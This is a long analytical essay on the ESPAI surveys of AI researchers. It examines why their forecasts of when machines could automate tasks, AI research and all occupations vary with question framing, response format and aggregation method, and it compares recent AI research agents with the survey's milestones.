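The organizers could combine several of these by writing eight versions of the survey, which would vary whether the question asks about tasks or occupations, whether the job questions are included, and whether the assumption about science is included. In 2023, 2,488 people answered either the HLMI or the FAOL question, enough for about 311 per version. To measure the effect of each factor, the organizers could then compare about 1,244 people with 1,244 others. They could also ask some people both questions, in random order, to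 find out how many give contradictory dates when they see the two definitions together.

No ESPAI edition with published results includes any of these experiments. Grace explains that the team keeps the questions almost identical so that it can report changes over time, and keeps all the framings because earlier answers depended on the framing. Repeating the same two question paths measures the gap again but doesn't show which difference between them causes it. The 2022 edition recontacted people from earlier surveys, but AI Impacts gave them the same questions as before, so nobody switched from tasks to occupations. Zhang and colleagues changed the threshold, the comparison worker, the cost requirement and the assumption about science all at once, and didn't include an FAOL question.

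## Do forecasts change when the question names a piece of AI research instead of the job?

Respondents in 2023 gave much earlier dates for automating pieces of AI research than for automating the job of AI researcher. In their combined forecast, machines had a 50% chance of being able to run a machine learning study and write a publishable paper about it by 2042, but didn't reach a 50% chance of automating the whole job until after 2050. The questions about pieces of research also set a different standard of success, so only part of the difference is due to the job involving more than writing papers.

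### From fine-tuning a model to doing the whole job

The organizers added three research tasks to the survey in 2023. In each, the machine must work "without more input from humans". The table shortens the wordings, which Grace and colleagues print in full.

| Milestone | What the machine must do | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a model | Given a one-sentence description, download an open-source language model and train it further, so that it improves on a chosen benchmark | 2028 |
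| Replicate a paper | Repeat a study from a leading machine learning conference, to the standards of the ML Reproducibility Challenge | 2035 |
| Write a paper | Given a one-sentence research question, run a study and write a paper that a leading machine learning conference could accept | 2042 |
| AI researcher | Do the occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | After 2050 |

In the preprint, Grace and colleagues put replicating a paper 12 years away and writing one 19 years away. They report at least a 50% chance for fine-tuning by 2028.

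The preprint shows the date for AI researcher only as a point on a chart, without printing the year, but the order of the points gives limits. AI researcher comes after surgeon, which comes after solving a famous open problem in mathematics, forecast to be 27 years away, in 2050. Full automation of labor comes later than all of these, in 2116. The date for AI researcher is therefore between 2050 and 2116, at least eight years after the date for writing a paper.

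A former AI Impacts employee pointed out in *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* that respondents expected the jobs of AI researcher and surgeon to be automated later than any of the 39 tasks. That order is reasonable at least for AI researcher and the three research tasks, because a machine that can do everything an AI researcher does should be able to write an acceptable paper.

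Grace and colleagues don't report whether individual respondents kept to this order, but they have released the anonymized answers, so anyone could check. Each person saw four of the 39 tasks at random, so around 80 of the 774 people who answered the question about all occupations should also have seen the one about writing a paper.

### A different standard of success

A research task counts as "feasible" if a leading lab could build a system to do it within a year at any cost, but an occupation is automatable only when machines can do it better and more cheaply than people.

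Suppose that in 2030 a leading lab could build a system in eleven months that writes acceptable papers for $1 million each. Writing a paper would then be feasible, but the job of AI researcher would not be automatable, even if it consisted only of writing papers, because nobody would have built the system yet and a human researcher could write the paper for less. The machine's paper might also be worse than the human's, since it only has to be good enough for a conference to accept.

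Allowing the lab a year to build the system can explain at most one year of the gap. Cost could explain more, but nobody asked respondents what price they had in mind. If the price of running such a system halved every year, a system that was twice too expensive at first would take one year to become competitive, and one that was a thousand times too expensive would take ten.

The paper-writing task also covers less work than an AI researcher's job. Somebody gives the machine a research question, whereas a researcher usually has to find the question, judge whether it is worth months of effort and notice when the project should change direction. The three research tasks are narrow and well specified, but reading "task" that narrowly in the definition of HLMI would be a mistake.

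To find out how much of the gap comes from the standard and how much from the work, the organizers would need to ask about both kinds of work under both standards. They have asked only two of those four questions.

| | A leading lab could build it within a year, at any cost | Better and more cheaply than people |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a paper | 2042 | No question |
| The whole job of AI researcher | No question | After 2050 |

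If respondents said a leading lab could build a machine to do the whole job by about 2042, regardless of cost, cost and quality would account for most of the gap. If they still gave a date after 2050, the gap would be mainly due to the extra work in the job.

### How researchers answered about their own job

Respondents skipped the AI-researcher question more than any other. Grace and colleagues report that on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, but only 90.3% answered the AI-researcher question in the fixed-probabilities format. They don't know why. The missing answers can't have moved the median date far. The true median would be the current 55th percentile if everyone who skipped the question would have answered "never", and the current 45th if they would all have given very early dates.

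In the fixed-probabilities format, the average wait for a 50% chance also fell by 22 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after trimming extreme answers (confidence interval 9 to 35 years). AI Impacts puts the drop in the aggregate forecast at a quarter of a century. Since the 2023 date is after 2050, the 2022 date must have been after about 2075.

Respondents revised their forecasts for the other named jobs much less. On the same trimmed measure, the wait fell by 6 years for surgeon and 3.5 years for retail salesperson, and it hardly changed for truck driver. Part of the difference arises because a longer wait can shrink by more years. But ChatGPT and GPT-4, which can both write code, came out in the fourteen months between the surveys. AI researchers write a lot of code, and they may have revised the date for their own job because they had seen a machine do some of it.

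The three research tasks were new in 2023, so they have no earlier forecasts for comparison. The most similar task that appeared in both years was proving theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal. Its forecast date changed by an estimated less than a month, with an interval of about seven years either way, which doesn't overlap with the interval for the change in the AI researcher forecast. Whatever changed respondents' minds about their own job did not make them expect machines to do mathematics research sooner.

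Researchers expect their own job to be automated later than the surgeon's, as they did in 2016. Computing and mathematics was also the most common category among the jobs they named as likely to be automated last. The category result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because its 91 answers are equal to only about 12% of the 774 people who went on to answer the question about all occupations, and the category also includes programmers and statisticians. Respondents had also just entered a date for AI researcher, which may have put the job in their minds.

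### Self-regard or inside knowledge?

AI researchers' answers seem a little vain. They expect their own job to be automated decades after some of the tasks it consists of, and people who have spent years learning a skill may not like to think that a machine could soon have it. Their forecast that AI research will be automated later than surgery would be more credible if surgeons agreed.

Vanity doesn't explain the changes between 2022 and 2023 very well, though. If researchers were protecting their opinion of themselves, they should have revised the date for their own job least, but they brought it forward by much more than the date for surgeons. Vanity could still have played a part, because a date can move 22 years earlier and still be too late.

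Researchers also know things about their work that outsiders don't. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers on behalf of the research group Epoch AI about their work and which parts of it could be automated. The researchers thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and they named reasoning, novelty and reliability as the difficulties. They expected near-term automation to concentrate on coding. If they had only wanted to defend their profession, they would have had little reason to say so, because coding takes up much of a researcher's day.

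Inside knowledge can also mislead people. An AI researcher knows hundreds of small ways in which a project can go wrong, but may picture surgery as cutting and stitching. Even without vanity, the researcher will then think their own job is harder to automate, because more of its obstacles come to mind. A survey could test this by asking AI researchers and surgeons about both jobs. If each group predicted that its own job would be automated last, the forecasts would depend more on who was answering than on the jobs themselves. To separate vanity from detailed knowledge, the organizers could add a job that AI researchers know well but don't hold, such as managing a computing cluster.

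I expect inside knowledge to help more in predicting which parts of the job machines will take over first than in predicting when.

The events of 2026 fit that pattern. Engineering was automated first, as Owen's interviewees expected, but much sooner than the survey's dates implied.

### Which milestones have machines reached?

By December 2026 machines could fine-tune a model without help. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents completed all of the engineering without human help. Fine-tuning an open model is a much smaller job, and any improvement on the chosen benchmark is enough to succeed.

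The milestone of replicating a paper is harder to judge. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) introduces Faraday, an agent that repeats studies that require only a computer. Faraday replicated claims from a number of papers but failed on several whose results its developers believe are sound. The survey's wording, "given a study", could mean that the machine must manage some studies or nearly any study. If some are enough, machines have probably reached the milestone, nine years before the forecast date. Faraday has not reached it on the stricter reading, but its developers limited its time and computing, whereas the survey's standard is what one of the richest labs could build within a year.

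The evidence is mixed on whether AI has reached the paper-writing milestone. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that thinks of research ideas, runs the experiments and writes the manuscript. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine learning conference. Workshops usually accept weaker papers than the conferences that host them, so this falls short of the milestone as the survey words it. But The AI Scientist also does more than the milestone requires, because it can find its own research question.

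The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues comes closer to the survey's wording, since their agents started from questions that had already led human researchers to conference submissions. The researchers who wrote the two papers graded the agents' work and rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and people who have spent months on a question may be harder to satisfy than an ordinary reviewer. The survey question requires only a paper that a conference "could" accept, and reviewers disagree so often that a mediocre paper sometimes gets in.

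The survey also counts a task as feasible if a leading lab could build a system to do it within a year. By that standard, writing an acceptable paper may already be feasible, although neither experiment demonstrated it at a main conference.

The occupation of AI researcher also includes finding a good research question. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents the questions, and the results still did not satisfy the original authors.

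*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, by Faraday's developers, also says that people should keep inspecting the results of agents like Faraday, even once such agents can reliably judge whether a study replicates. The survey's definition requires "unaided" machines, and a person who has to check whether a machine's findings are real is still doing part of the researcher's job. On the evidence so far, machines have not reached the survey's milestone.

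### Has AI research been automated?

People who disagree about this are often answering different questions. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took the wider view in *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), writing that AI systems could now automate "a major component of AI R&D" and that this was speeding up the people who work on it. His evidence is mostly about coding. He cites measurements by METR, an independent evaluator, of the longest tasks that models complete half of the time. In 2022 these were tasks that take a skilled person about 30 seconds, and in 2026 they were tasks that take about 12 hours.

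AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the two NeurIPS papers, takes the narrower view. It argues that most tests use tasks whose success is easy to verify, while success in much of AI research is not. Both accounts can be right, because a machine that succeeds half the time at a 12-hour programming task can save a researcher a lot of work without meeting the survey's standard of doing the job better than a person.

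Companies' own thresholds use other wordings. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, Google DeepMind's documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model lists two critical capability levels for machine learning research, one for automating it and one for accelerating it, and marks both as not reached. This is also compatible with Clark's claim, because a model can speed up research without speeding it up enough to cross a company's threshold.

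Epoch AI has divided AI research and development into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. Researchers could avoid a yes-or-no answer by tracking the share of automated tasks over time. But a high share would not show that the job was nearly automatable. If machines did 55 of 60 tasks and people still had to do the other five, the occupation would not meet the survey's definition, and those five tasks might limit the speed of the whole process.

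Journalists can also change the wording slightly when they report the forecasts. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reported that AI researchers gave a 50% chance of machines doing "every job" better and more cheaply by 2047. That date came from respondents who were asked about every task. Those asked about every job gave 2116, and they put even the single job of AI researcher later than 2050.

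## Why do forecasts come later when people are asked about fixed years?

Forecasts for the same milestone also change depending on whether researchers are asked to estimate years or probabilities. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, researchers who estimated years for given probabilities (the fixed-probabilities format) gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040, 17 years away. Among those who estimated probabilities for given years (the fixed-years format), the combined forecast reached 50% in 2057, 34 years away.

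Nobody has established why the formats give different dates, or which date is more accurate. The effect is smaller than that of asking about occupations instead of tasks, but it appears in nearly every timing question, including the one about AI researchers.

### One job, two answers

The gap between the formats was large in the 2016 answers about the job of AI researcher. Going by median answers, the fixed-probabilities group gave a 50% chance of automation by 2066, fifty years after the survey, and the fixed-years group gave 10%.

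A journalist could truthfully have reported either that researchers saw a 50% chance of their job being automatable by 2066, or that they thought this very unlikely.

The same comparison works wherever a date from one format matches a period from the other. The table uses the 2016 medians from AI Impacts and the 2023 medians from Adamczewski.

| Milestone | Period | Chance, fixed-probabilities format | Chance, fixed-years format |
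|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver, 2016 | 10 years | 50% | 50% |
| Truck driver, 2016 | 20 years | 90% | 75% |
| Retail salesperson, 2016 | 20 years | 90% | 60% |
| Surgeon, 2016 | 10 years | 10% | 5% |
| AI researcher, 2016 | 50 years | 50% | 10% |
| FAOL, 2016 | 50 years | 10% | 3% |
| HLMI, 2016 | 40 years | 50% | 30% |
| HLMI, 2023 | 20 years | 50% | 30% |

The two formats agree only on truck drivers after ten years. The gap is widest for AI researchers, at 40 percentage points, but part of it may be chance because only about fifty people answered the occupation questions in each format.

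The gap between the two formats is too widespread to come from a few eccentric answers. Adamczewski gives the example of retail salespeople in the 2023 survey. When respondents were asked about fixed years, the median answer was a 50% chance within 20 years. When they were asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance, about 85% thought it would take 20 years or less.

### How general is the effect?

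The effect also appeared outside ESPAI, in the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues. They report that the fixed-probabilities format made forecasts of human-level machine intelligence 57% shorter, but their regression coefficient of −0.57 is on a logarithmic scale. Since e^−0.57 is about 0.57, the forecasts were 57% as long, or 43% shorter. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the result would not survive a correction for the number of comparisons they made. The equivalent coefficient in Grace and colleagues' 2018 paper is −0.34, which means forecasts were about 29% shorter.

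The difference was 50% in 2023, but the effect has not necessarily grown, because that figure compares two combined forecasts while the earlier ones are averages across individuals. The change in opinion after ChatGPT was still visible despite this difference. Even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was shorter than the 2022 forecast of 37 years, which combined both formats.

The effect also appears among people who aren't AI researchers. Before the 2016 survey, AI Impacts tried the questions on workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. For most of the questions, these workers gave later forecasts when asked about fixed years.

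Levermore (2023), writing for the research group Rethink Priorities, doubted that the effect was so consistent. He sampled ten of the 2016 survey's 32 narrow tasks and compared the two formats at the ten-year mark. He counted five tasks for which the fixed-years forecast was later, three for which it was the same and two for which it was earlier. But one of the five, transcribing speech, should have been counted as earlier, because its median chance within ten years was 65% in the fixed-years format and 50% in the other.

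The full list of tasks supports AI Impacts more than his sample does. At ten years, the fixed-years forecast was later for 22 tasks, the same for five and earlier for four, and the medians for the remaining task don't show which of these applies. Between 24 and 52 people answered about each task across both formats, so any single comparison could be wrong, but the fixed-years forecast was later for a clear majority of tasks.

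His sample also happened to include none of the 13 tasks, out of 32, with the most regular pattern. For each of these, the fixed-probabilities group expected a 50% chance in less than ten years, and the fixed-years forecast was later.

The clearest exception is *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, a survey on a different subject. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive or feel things from its own point of view. They used both formats and, after fitting a curve to each person's answers, found no significant difference between the median dates (p = 0.88).

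The researchers' raw answers were less uniform. For 2100, the median chance was 70% in the fixed-years format and 90% in the other, so the fixed-years forecast was later, as usual. For 2034, the fixed-years median was 25%. The other group reached 10% in 2030 and 50% in 2050, and a straight line between those points gives about 18% for 2034, so here the fixed-years forecast was, if anything, slightly earlier.

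Dreksler and colleagues changed the fixed values in the questions as well as the subject. Their fixed dates were 2024, 2034 and 2100, so respondents first estimated the chance that such a system already existed. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents could not answer "never", which may have made those forecasts too early. Without that restriction, the two formats might have agreed more closely at 2100.

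### Why would the blanks matter?

One possibility is that respondents who are asked about 10, 20 and 50 years assume that the organizers expect the event somewhere in that range. For a task that is only a few years away, this assumption would make forecasts later. The forecasts for winning the World Series of Poker fit this explanation well. The fixed-probabilities group gave it a 90% chance within five and a half years, but the fixed-years group gave it only 70% within ten.

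The hint that the event belongs between 10 and 50 years can't explain the answers about AI researchers, though. The fixed-probabilities group put the 50% point at 50 years, the far end of that range, so the hint should have made the fixed-years group's forecast earlier, but it was much later.

For distant milestones, a better explanation is that respondents default to low probabilities. A respondent who can't picture a machine running a research program can enter 0% or 1% and move on. At least half of the fixed-years group gave the AI researcher milestone a 0% chance within ten years. Dismissing a milestone is harder in the fixed-probabilities format, because respondents are asked when the chance will reach 50% and 90%, which implies that it will. Some ESPAI respondents still answered "never", but they had to reject the question's premise to do so.

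Another kind of default may affect answers about the near tasks. People who don't know often say "fifty-fifty", and for nine of the 32 tasks the median chance within ten years was exactly 50%. Round numbers are also common in the other format, where the median wait for a 50% chance was exactly ten years for 15 tasks. Answering 50% makes the forecast too late when respondents actually believe a task will almost certainly be feasible in ten years. But it makes the forecast too early when they believe a milestone is very unlikely, so this habit can't explain the AI-researcher answers.

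A third explanation is that people underestimate large amounts relative to small ones, whether the question asks for an amount of time or of work. *To Read Two Pages, I Need 5 Minutes* (Halkjelsvik, Jørgensen and Teigen, 2011) suggested this for everyday estimates. Earlier research had found that people underestimate how long large tasks take and often overestimate small ones, so they seem to expect to work faster on large tasks. Halkjelsvik and colleagues instead asked how much work people could do in a given time, testing students on reading, IT professionals on software projects and other participants on an imagined walk. With this question, people seemed to expect to work more slowly over long periods.

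Something similar could happen in ESPAI. Respondents estimate a number of years in the fixed-probabilities format and a probability in the fixed-years format. If they tend to underestimate large values, their forecasts would come out earlier in the first format and later in the second, for both near tasks and distant jobs.

But a probability isn't an amount of work, and the 2023 answers on HLMI don't fully fit this explanation. If people mainly underestimate the larger quantities, the two formats should nearly agree at the smallest probability and differ more as the probability rises. The median respondents reached a 10% chance at 5 years when asked about fixed probabilities and at 10 years when asked about fixed years. They reached a 50% chance at 20 and 40 years, respectively. The wait was already twice as long at 10%, so something must affect the first answer as well.

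The organizers could test these ideas by changing the questions for some respondents. If the years act as a hint, asking about 20, 50 and 100 years should change the probabilities people give for 20 and 50. If people start from their first answer and adjust it too little, asking first for the 90% date or about the longest period should shrink the gap or reverse it. Adding a "never" box to the fixed-probabilities format would show how many people give a date only because the question requires one.

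### Which format gets better answers?

Researchers who study forecasting have compared the two formats on questions with known answers, and each format has come out ahead on something.

*A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) found a slight but consistent advantage for fixing the values, as the fixed-years format does. Participants' answers were more accurate and more precise, and their probabilities more reliably rose with the values, as they should. The method was also slightly faster, and most participants preferred it. But participants made a series of comparisons, whereas ESPAI respondents type three numbers into boxes, so the advantage may not carry over to ESPAI.

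Companies often ask software developers for the minimum and maximum effort that a project could need. Jørgensen, in *Realism in Assessment of Effort Estimation Uncertainty*, argues that this makes developers underestimate the uncertainty. He proposes that someone else choose the values and ask the developers how likely the project is to exceed them. ESPAI's fixed-probabilities answers also imply less uncertainty than its fixed-years answers. In the 2023 survey, the median chance of HLMI took 15 years to rise from 10% to 50% in the fixed-probabilities format, and 30 years in the fixed-years format. This could mean the fixed-probabilities group was overconfident, but it doesn't show whether their dates were too early.

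Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) found more support for fixed probabilities in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*. They had 1,147 people forecast quantities such as exchange rates in both formats over several surveys. The correlation between a person's accuracy in the first and last surveys was 0.58 with fixed probabilities and 0.26 with fixed values. But participants made more mistakes with fixed probabilities, such as entering numbers that went down when they should have gone up.

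That result helps an organizer who wants to find the best forecasters. But ESPAI's purpose is to combine everyone's answers into one date, and a format that is good for ranking people can still make all of their forecasts too early. Grace and colleagues wrote in 2018 that they used both formats because the literature gave no clear guidance on which was more accurate, and the later studies have added little guidance.

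### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

A more direct test is to check the 2016 forecasts against what has happened since. In February 2023, Levermore judged which of the 32 narrow tasks AI systems had publicly accomplished. To match the survey's definition of "feasible", he allowed labs an extra year and scored the forecasts at five and a half years after the survey. He counted ten tasks as feasible by then, with a plausible range of 7 to 15, while the respondents' answers implied about nine.

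He then calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, *o* is 1 if the task became feasible and 0 if it didn't, and *N* is the number of tasks. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answered 50% would get 0.25. Levermore compared the researchers' score with the scores they would have had if all their dates had been later or earlier.

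| Version of the forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every wait 1.5 times as long | about 0.27 |
| Every wait 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| Actual forecasts | 0.21 |
| Every wait 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 |
| Every wait 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled at random among the tasks | 0.31 |

Levermore concluded that the researchers had done fairly well. They were about right on the overall pace, but their score of 0.21 is not impressive. Ten of the 32 tasks (31%) became feasible, and someone who had given every task a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21. That person would have needed hindsight to choose 31%, but would not have needed to know which tasks were easier.

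The forecasts' lack of precision came partly from his method. When a task's 10% date had passed and its 50% date hadn't, he counted the forecast as 10%, however close the 50% date was. Of the 24 tasks he scored at 10%, six had become feasible. But drawing a straight line between the two dates instead gives a score of about 0.22, so the rounding didn't make the researchers look much worse than they were.

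The score also depends on who judges what machines have achieved. It rose from 0.19 to 0.21 after readers persuaded Levermore to change his verdict on two tasks. Zhang and colleagues checked the 2016 forecasts as of January 2022 and counted only two milestones as reached, while the forecasts implied about four. One of the two was beating professional testers at Atari games, which they dated to March 2020, but Levermore still marked that task as unmet three years later.

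Neither check shows which format was more accurate. Zhang and colleagues combined the two formats, and Levermore left out the fixed-years answers because their shortest period, ten years, had not yet ended. That period ended in mid-2026, so the accuracy of the two formats can now be compared at the same date, but nobody seems to have published this comparison.

The two groups can be partly compared on the ten tasks that Levermore already counted as feasible. The fixed-probabilities group did better on these, having given a higher chance within ten years to six of them, the same chance to three and a lower chance to one. But counting only tasks that succeeded favors the more optimistic group. The fixed-probabilities group was also more confident about 16 of the other 22 tasks, and each of those that was still infeasible in mid-2026 counts against it. Some of them are now feasible. For example,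 Levermore marked writing a good high school history essay as unmet in early 2023, but AI systems can plainly do it now. The fixed-years group had given that only a 25% chance within ten years, while the fixed-probabilities group had expected an even chance after seven. A fair comparison would require checking whether each of the 22 tasks is now feasible.

### From five years to fifty

Even a complete score for the tasks would be little help in predicting when machines will be able to do the whole job of AI researcher. In 2016 researchers could judge many of the tasks by considering how much existing systems had to improve. A forecast for fifty years ahead depends on discoveries that nobody has made, and on how much money and computing power people will devote to looking for them. Levermore says he found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well over a few years also do so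 over decades.

The 2019 survey found no significant correlation between milestone dates and HLMI dates. If the same holds for the job of AI researcher, someone could forecast the poker and Python milestones correctly without having any special insight into the automation of research.

A good score for the 2016 respondents may not apply to later respondents, even though they came from the same field. Grace and colleagues compared 18 of the tasks across the surveys and found that the forecast dates for 15 had moved later since 2016, so at least some of those tasks must now have a different score.

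The forecasts of when machines could do an AI researcher's job have hardly been tested. The fixed-years group gave a 0% chance by 2026 and the fixed-probabilities group gave less than 10%, so both forecasts are consistent with machines still being unable to do the whole job. The groups disagree most about 2066. If machines can do the job by then, the fixed-probabilities forecast of 50% will get a Brier score of 0.25 and the fixed-years forecast of 10% will get 0.81 (lower is better). If they can't, the scores will be 0.25 and 0.01. Either way, one format will score much better than the other, but that could be luck because the scores depend on a single outcome.

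## How much do the analysts' choices change the headline dates?

Analysts calculated the headline dates of 2047 and 2116 from thousands of separate answers, and other reasonable methods give other dates. The original analysis of the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that machines could do all tasks (HLMI) by 2047. Adamczewski's reanalysis of the same data gave a 20% chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048.

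Two decisions produce nearly all of that difference. He combined the answers about tasks with the answers about occupations (FAOL), and he took the median of the respondents' forecasts instead of the mean used in the original analysis. He also changed the type of curve that turns each person's answers into a forecast, but this had very little effect.

### From three answers to a curve

To estimate what a respondent would have said about other years, the analysts draw a curve through or near that person's three answers. Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at 0% today and climb toward 100%. On such a curve, the chance that a milestone arrives within *t* years is:

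F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) × ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx, with the integral running from 0 to t/θ

Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. The analysts can adjust two numbers, *k* and *θ*. Raising *θ* stretches the curve along the time axis, and raising *k* makes it stay low for longer and then rise more abruptly.

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points, but it passes through a third only by chance. The median HLMI answers in the fixed-probabilities format happen to lie close to one such curve. They were 5, 20 and 50 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and a gamma curve with *k* = 1.5 that reaches 50% at 20 years reaches 10% at about 5 years and 90% at 53.

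A respondent who gives 10, 20 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance is harder to fit with a gamma curve. A curve that matches the first two answers reaches 90% after 35 years instead of 200, and one that matches the last two reaches 10% within a few months instead of after 10 years.

The original analysis resolved such conflicts by choosing the curve with the smallest squared error, which is the sum of (p − p̂)² over the three points, where *p* is the respondent's probability and *p̂* is the curve's. Adamczewski objects that this measure penalizes errors near 0% and 100% too little. If a respondent gives 90% and the curve gives 100%, the squared error is only 0.01. In his example, a respondent put the chance within 150 years at 90%, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. The curve's odds, meaning the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, were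 777 times the respondent's.

He recommends a different measure, the log loss:

−Σ [p ln(p̂) + (1 − p) ln(1 − p̂)]

This grows without limit as the probability a curve gives approaches 0 or 1 for something the respondent was unsure about. He informally estimated that the squared-error method fit more than 15% of the data extremely poorly.

### Why the type of curve hardly matters

Those bad fits have almost no effect on the combined forecast. It changed little when Adamczewski tried the log loss, two other standard families of curves, and curves he designed to pass through all three points exactly. He writes that he still doesn't fully understand why.

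This is partly because most of the gamma fits were acceptable. In the bad fits he examined, the curve was always furthest off at the 10% or the 90% point, whereas the headline dates are 50% dates.

Averaging also hides large differences between curves. Suppose someone gives the median FAOL answers in the fixed-years format, which were 0%, 2% and 10% within 10, 20 and 50 years. A Weibull curve and a lognormal curve, two common alternatives to the gamma, can each match all three answers to within one percentage point, but the Weibull reaches 50% after 142 years and the lognormal after 229. The aggregate forecast averages the curves' heights in each year rather than these dates, and in 2116 the two curves are only six percentage points apart, at 28% and 22%.

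The type of curve matters more for people who enter 0% three times. At least 15% of the FAOL respondents in the fixed-years format gave a 0% chance within 50 years. Any curve that starts rising late enough fits these answers perfectly, so the fitting software alone determines what these people contribute to the aggregate forecast after 2073.

### Averaging people who disagree

Once every respondent has a curve, the original method takes the mean of the probabilities in each year:

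F̄(t) = (1/N) × Σ Fᵢ(t)

The headline date is the year in which the mean probability reaches 50%. Adamczewski instead took the median probability in each year. An example with five invented respondents shows how this choice affects the date when opinion is split.

| Chance of FAOL by | 2060 | 2090 | 2120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| Respondent B | 30% | 95% | 99% |
| Respondent C | 2% | 20% | 90% |
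| Respondent D | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| Respondent E | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Mean** | 24% | 43% | 58% |
| **Median** | 2% | 20% | 90% |

If we draw straight lines between these years, the mean reaches 50% in 2104 and the median in 2103, so the choice between them hardly affects the headline date. It affects the other dates much more. The mean passes 20% before 2060, while the median gets there in 2090. The median passes 80% by 2116, but the mean can't reach 80% until D's or E's probability rises, because three people who are certain contribute only 60%.

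The median here is C's forecast, so extreme answers have little effect on it, but one changed answer can move it a lot when few people hold a middle view. If B had agreed with D, the median for 2120 would have dropped from 90% to 3%, while the mean would have dropped only from 58% to 39%.

The real FAOL answers are split similarly. Adamczewski plotted the respondents' fitted probabilities for several years. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority are very low and a small minority are high, which pulls the mean far above the median. For 2080 and 2100, the probabilities form one big cluster near 0% and another near 100%. By 2200 the median is above the mean, and by 2500 most respondents' probabilities are close to 100%, but a minority with lower probabilities pulls the mean down. The HLMI answers are less polarized and never form two such clusters.

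In the forecasts for the job of AI researcher, the median is also lower than the mean at first and higher later. Reporting the median instead of the mean therefore gives a later date for a small chance of automated AI research and an earlier date for a large chance.

Statisticians can also combine probabilities by taking the geometric mean of odds, a prominent recommendation that gives more weight to extreme forecasts. Adamczewski compares two pairs of forecasts, one of 1% and 10% and the other of 0.1% and 10%. The ordinary means are almost the same, at 5.5% and 5.05%, although the lower forecast in the second pair is a tenth of the lower forecast in the first. The geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2% and 1.0%.

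That sensitivity is useful only if people mean their extreme answers literally, and in this survey it makes the method unworkable. A single 0% makes the result 0%, and a 0% together with a 100% leaves it undefined. Analysts can avoid this by replacing extreme values with milder ones, but the result then depends heavily on the cutoffs they choose. Adamczewski found that the ordinary mean gives roughly what the geometric method would give if every forecast below 10% became 10% and every forecast above 90% became 90%. He considers those cutoffs too drastic, since the survey asks people when they would give a 10% and a 90% chance.

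### "Never" and other awkward answers

In the fixed-probabilities format, a few people wrote "never" or "infinity" where the survey asked for a number of years. Replacing these answers with 100 million years, as Grace and colleagues did for the 2023 data, makes the average wait meaningless but barely changes an average of probabilities. Someone who expects to wait 100 million years contributes a probability of about 0% to the average for 2116, as would someone who expects to wait 10,000. Grace and colleagues report that their results were insensitive to the number they chose.

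The 2022 analysis used a different rule, replacing "never" with the longest wait that any other respondent gave. The change of rule can't explain why the FAOL date moved 48 years earlier in 2023, because the 2023 rule used a larger number, which could only have moved the date later.

Dropping the "never" answers altogether would also have changed little. Fewer than 1% of the people asked about FAOL in the fixed-probabilities format seem to have written "never", and excluding them would raise the mean for 2116 by about a quarter of a percentage point. Zeros entered in the fixed-years format are far more common and lower the mean much more.

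Under other cleaning rules, the analysts excluded about 1,350 of the 2023 respondents' 17,793 answers to timing questions, or 7.6%. Most of the excluded answers were incomplete or gave probabilities that fell over time.

The analysts also removed 117 answers that looked valid but whose probabilities added up to 100%, all from people who had given falling probabilities on other questions. The survey wanted the total chance by the end of each of three periods, but someone who enters 50%, 30% and 20% has probably divided 100% among them. The same person might answer another question with 10%, 30% and 60%, but mean 10%, 40% and 100%. In that case, keeping the answer would make the forecast too late. Anyone who made the same mistake but always entered rising numbers is still in the data.

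The analysts also treated any answer between 2,000 and 3,000 years as a calendar year, so "2033" became 10 years. A respondent who really meant 2,500 years would be recorded as saying 477, but either number adds little or nothing to the average in 2116.

The HLMI question mistakenly asks about 40 years where the other questions ask about 50. This doesn't distort the calculation, because the analysts fit the curve to an answer at 40 years. It does prevent a direct comparison of the raw answers for the longest period, so combining HLMI and FAOL requires fitted curves. The mistake also can't explain the gap between them, because FAOL respondents were asked about ten more years and still gave much lower probabilities. If respondents treat the listed periods as a hint, the shorter one might have drawn HLMI forecasts slightly earlier, but nobody has tested this.

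### What the reanalysis changed

The table compares Adamczewski's preferred result with his own rerun of the original method. The rerun gives a 50% chance of FAOL by 2110, six years earlier than the published date of 2116.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
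| HLMI and FAOL combined, exact curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

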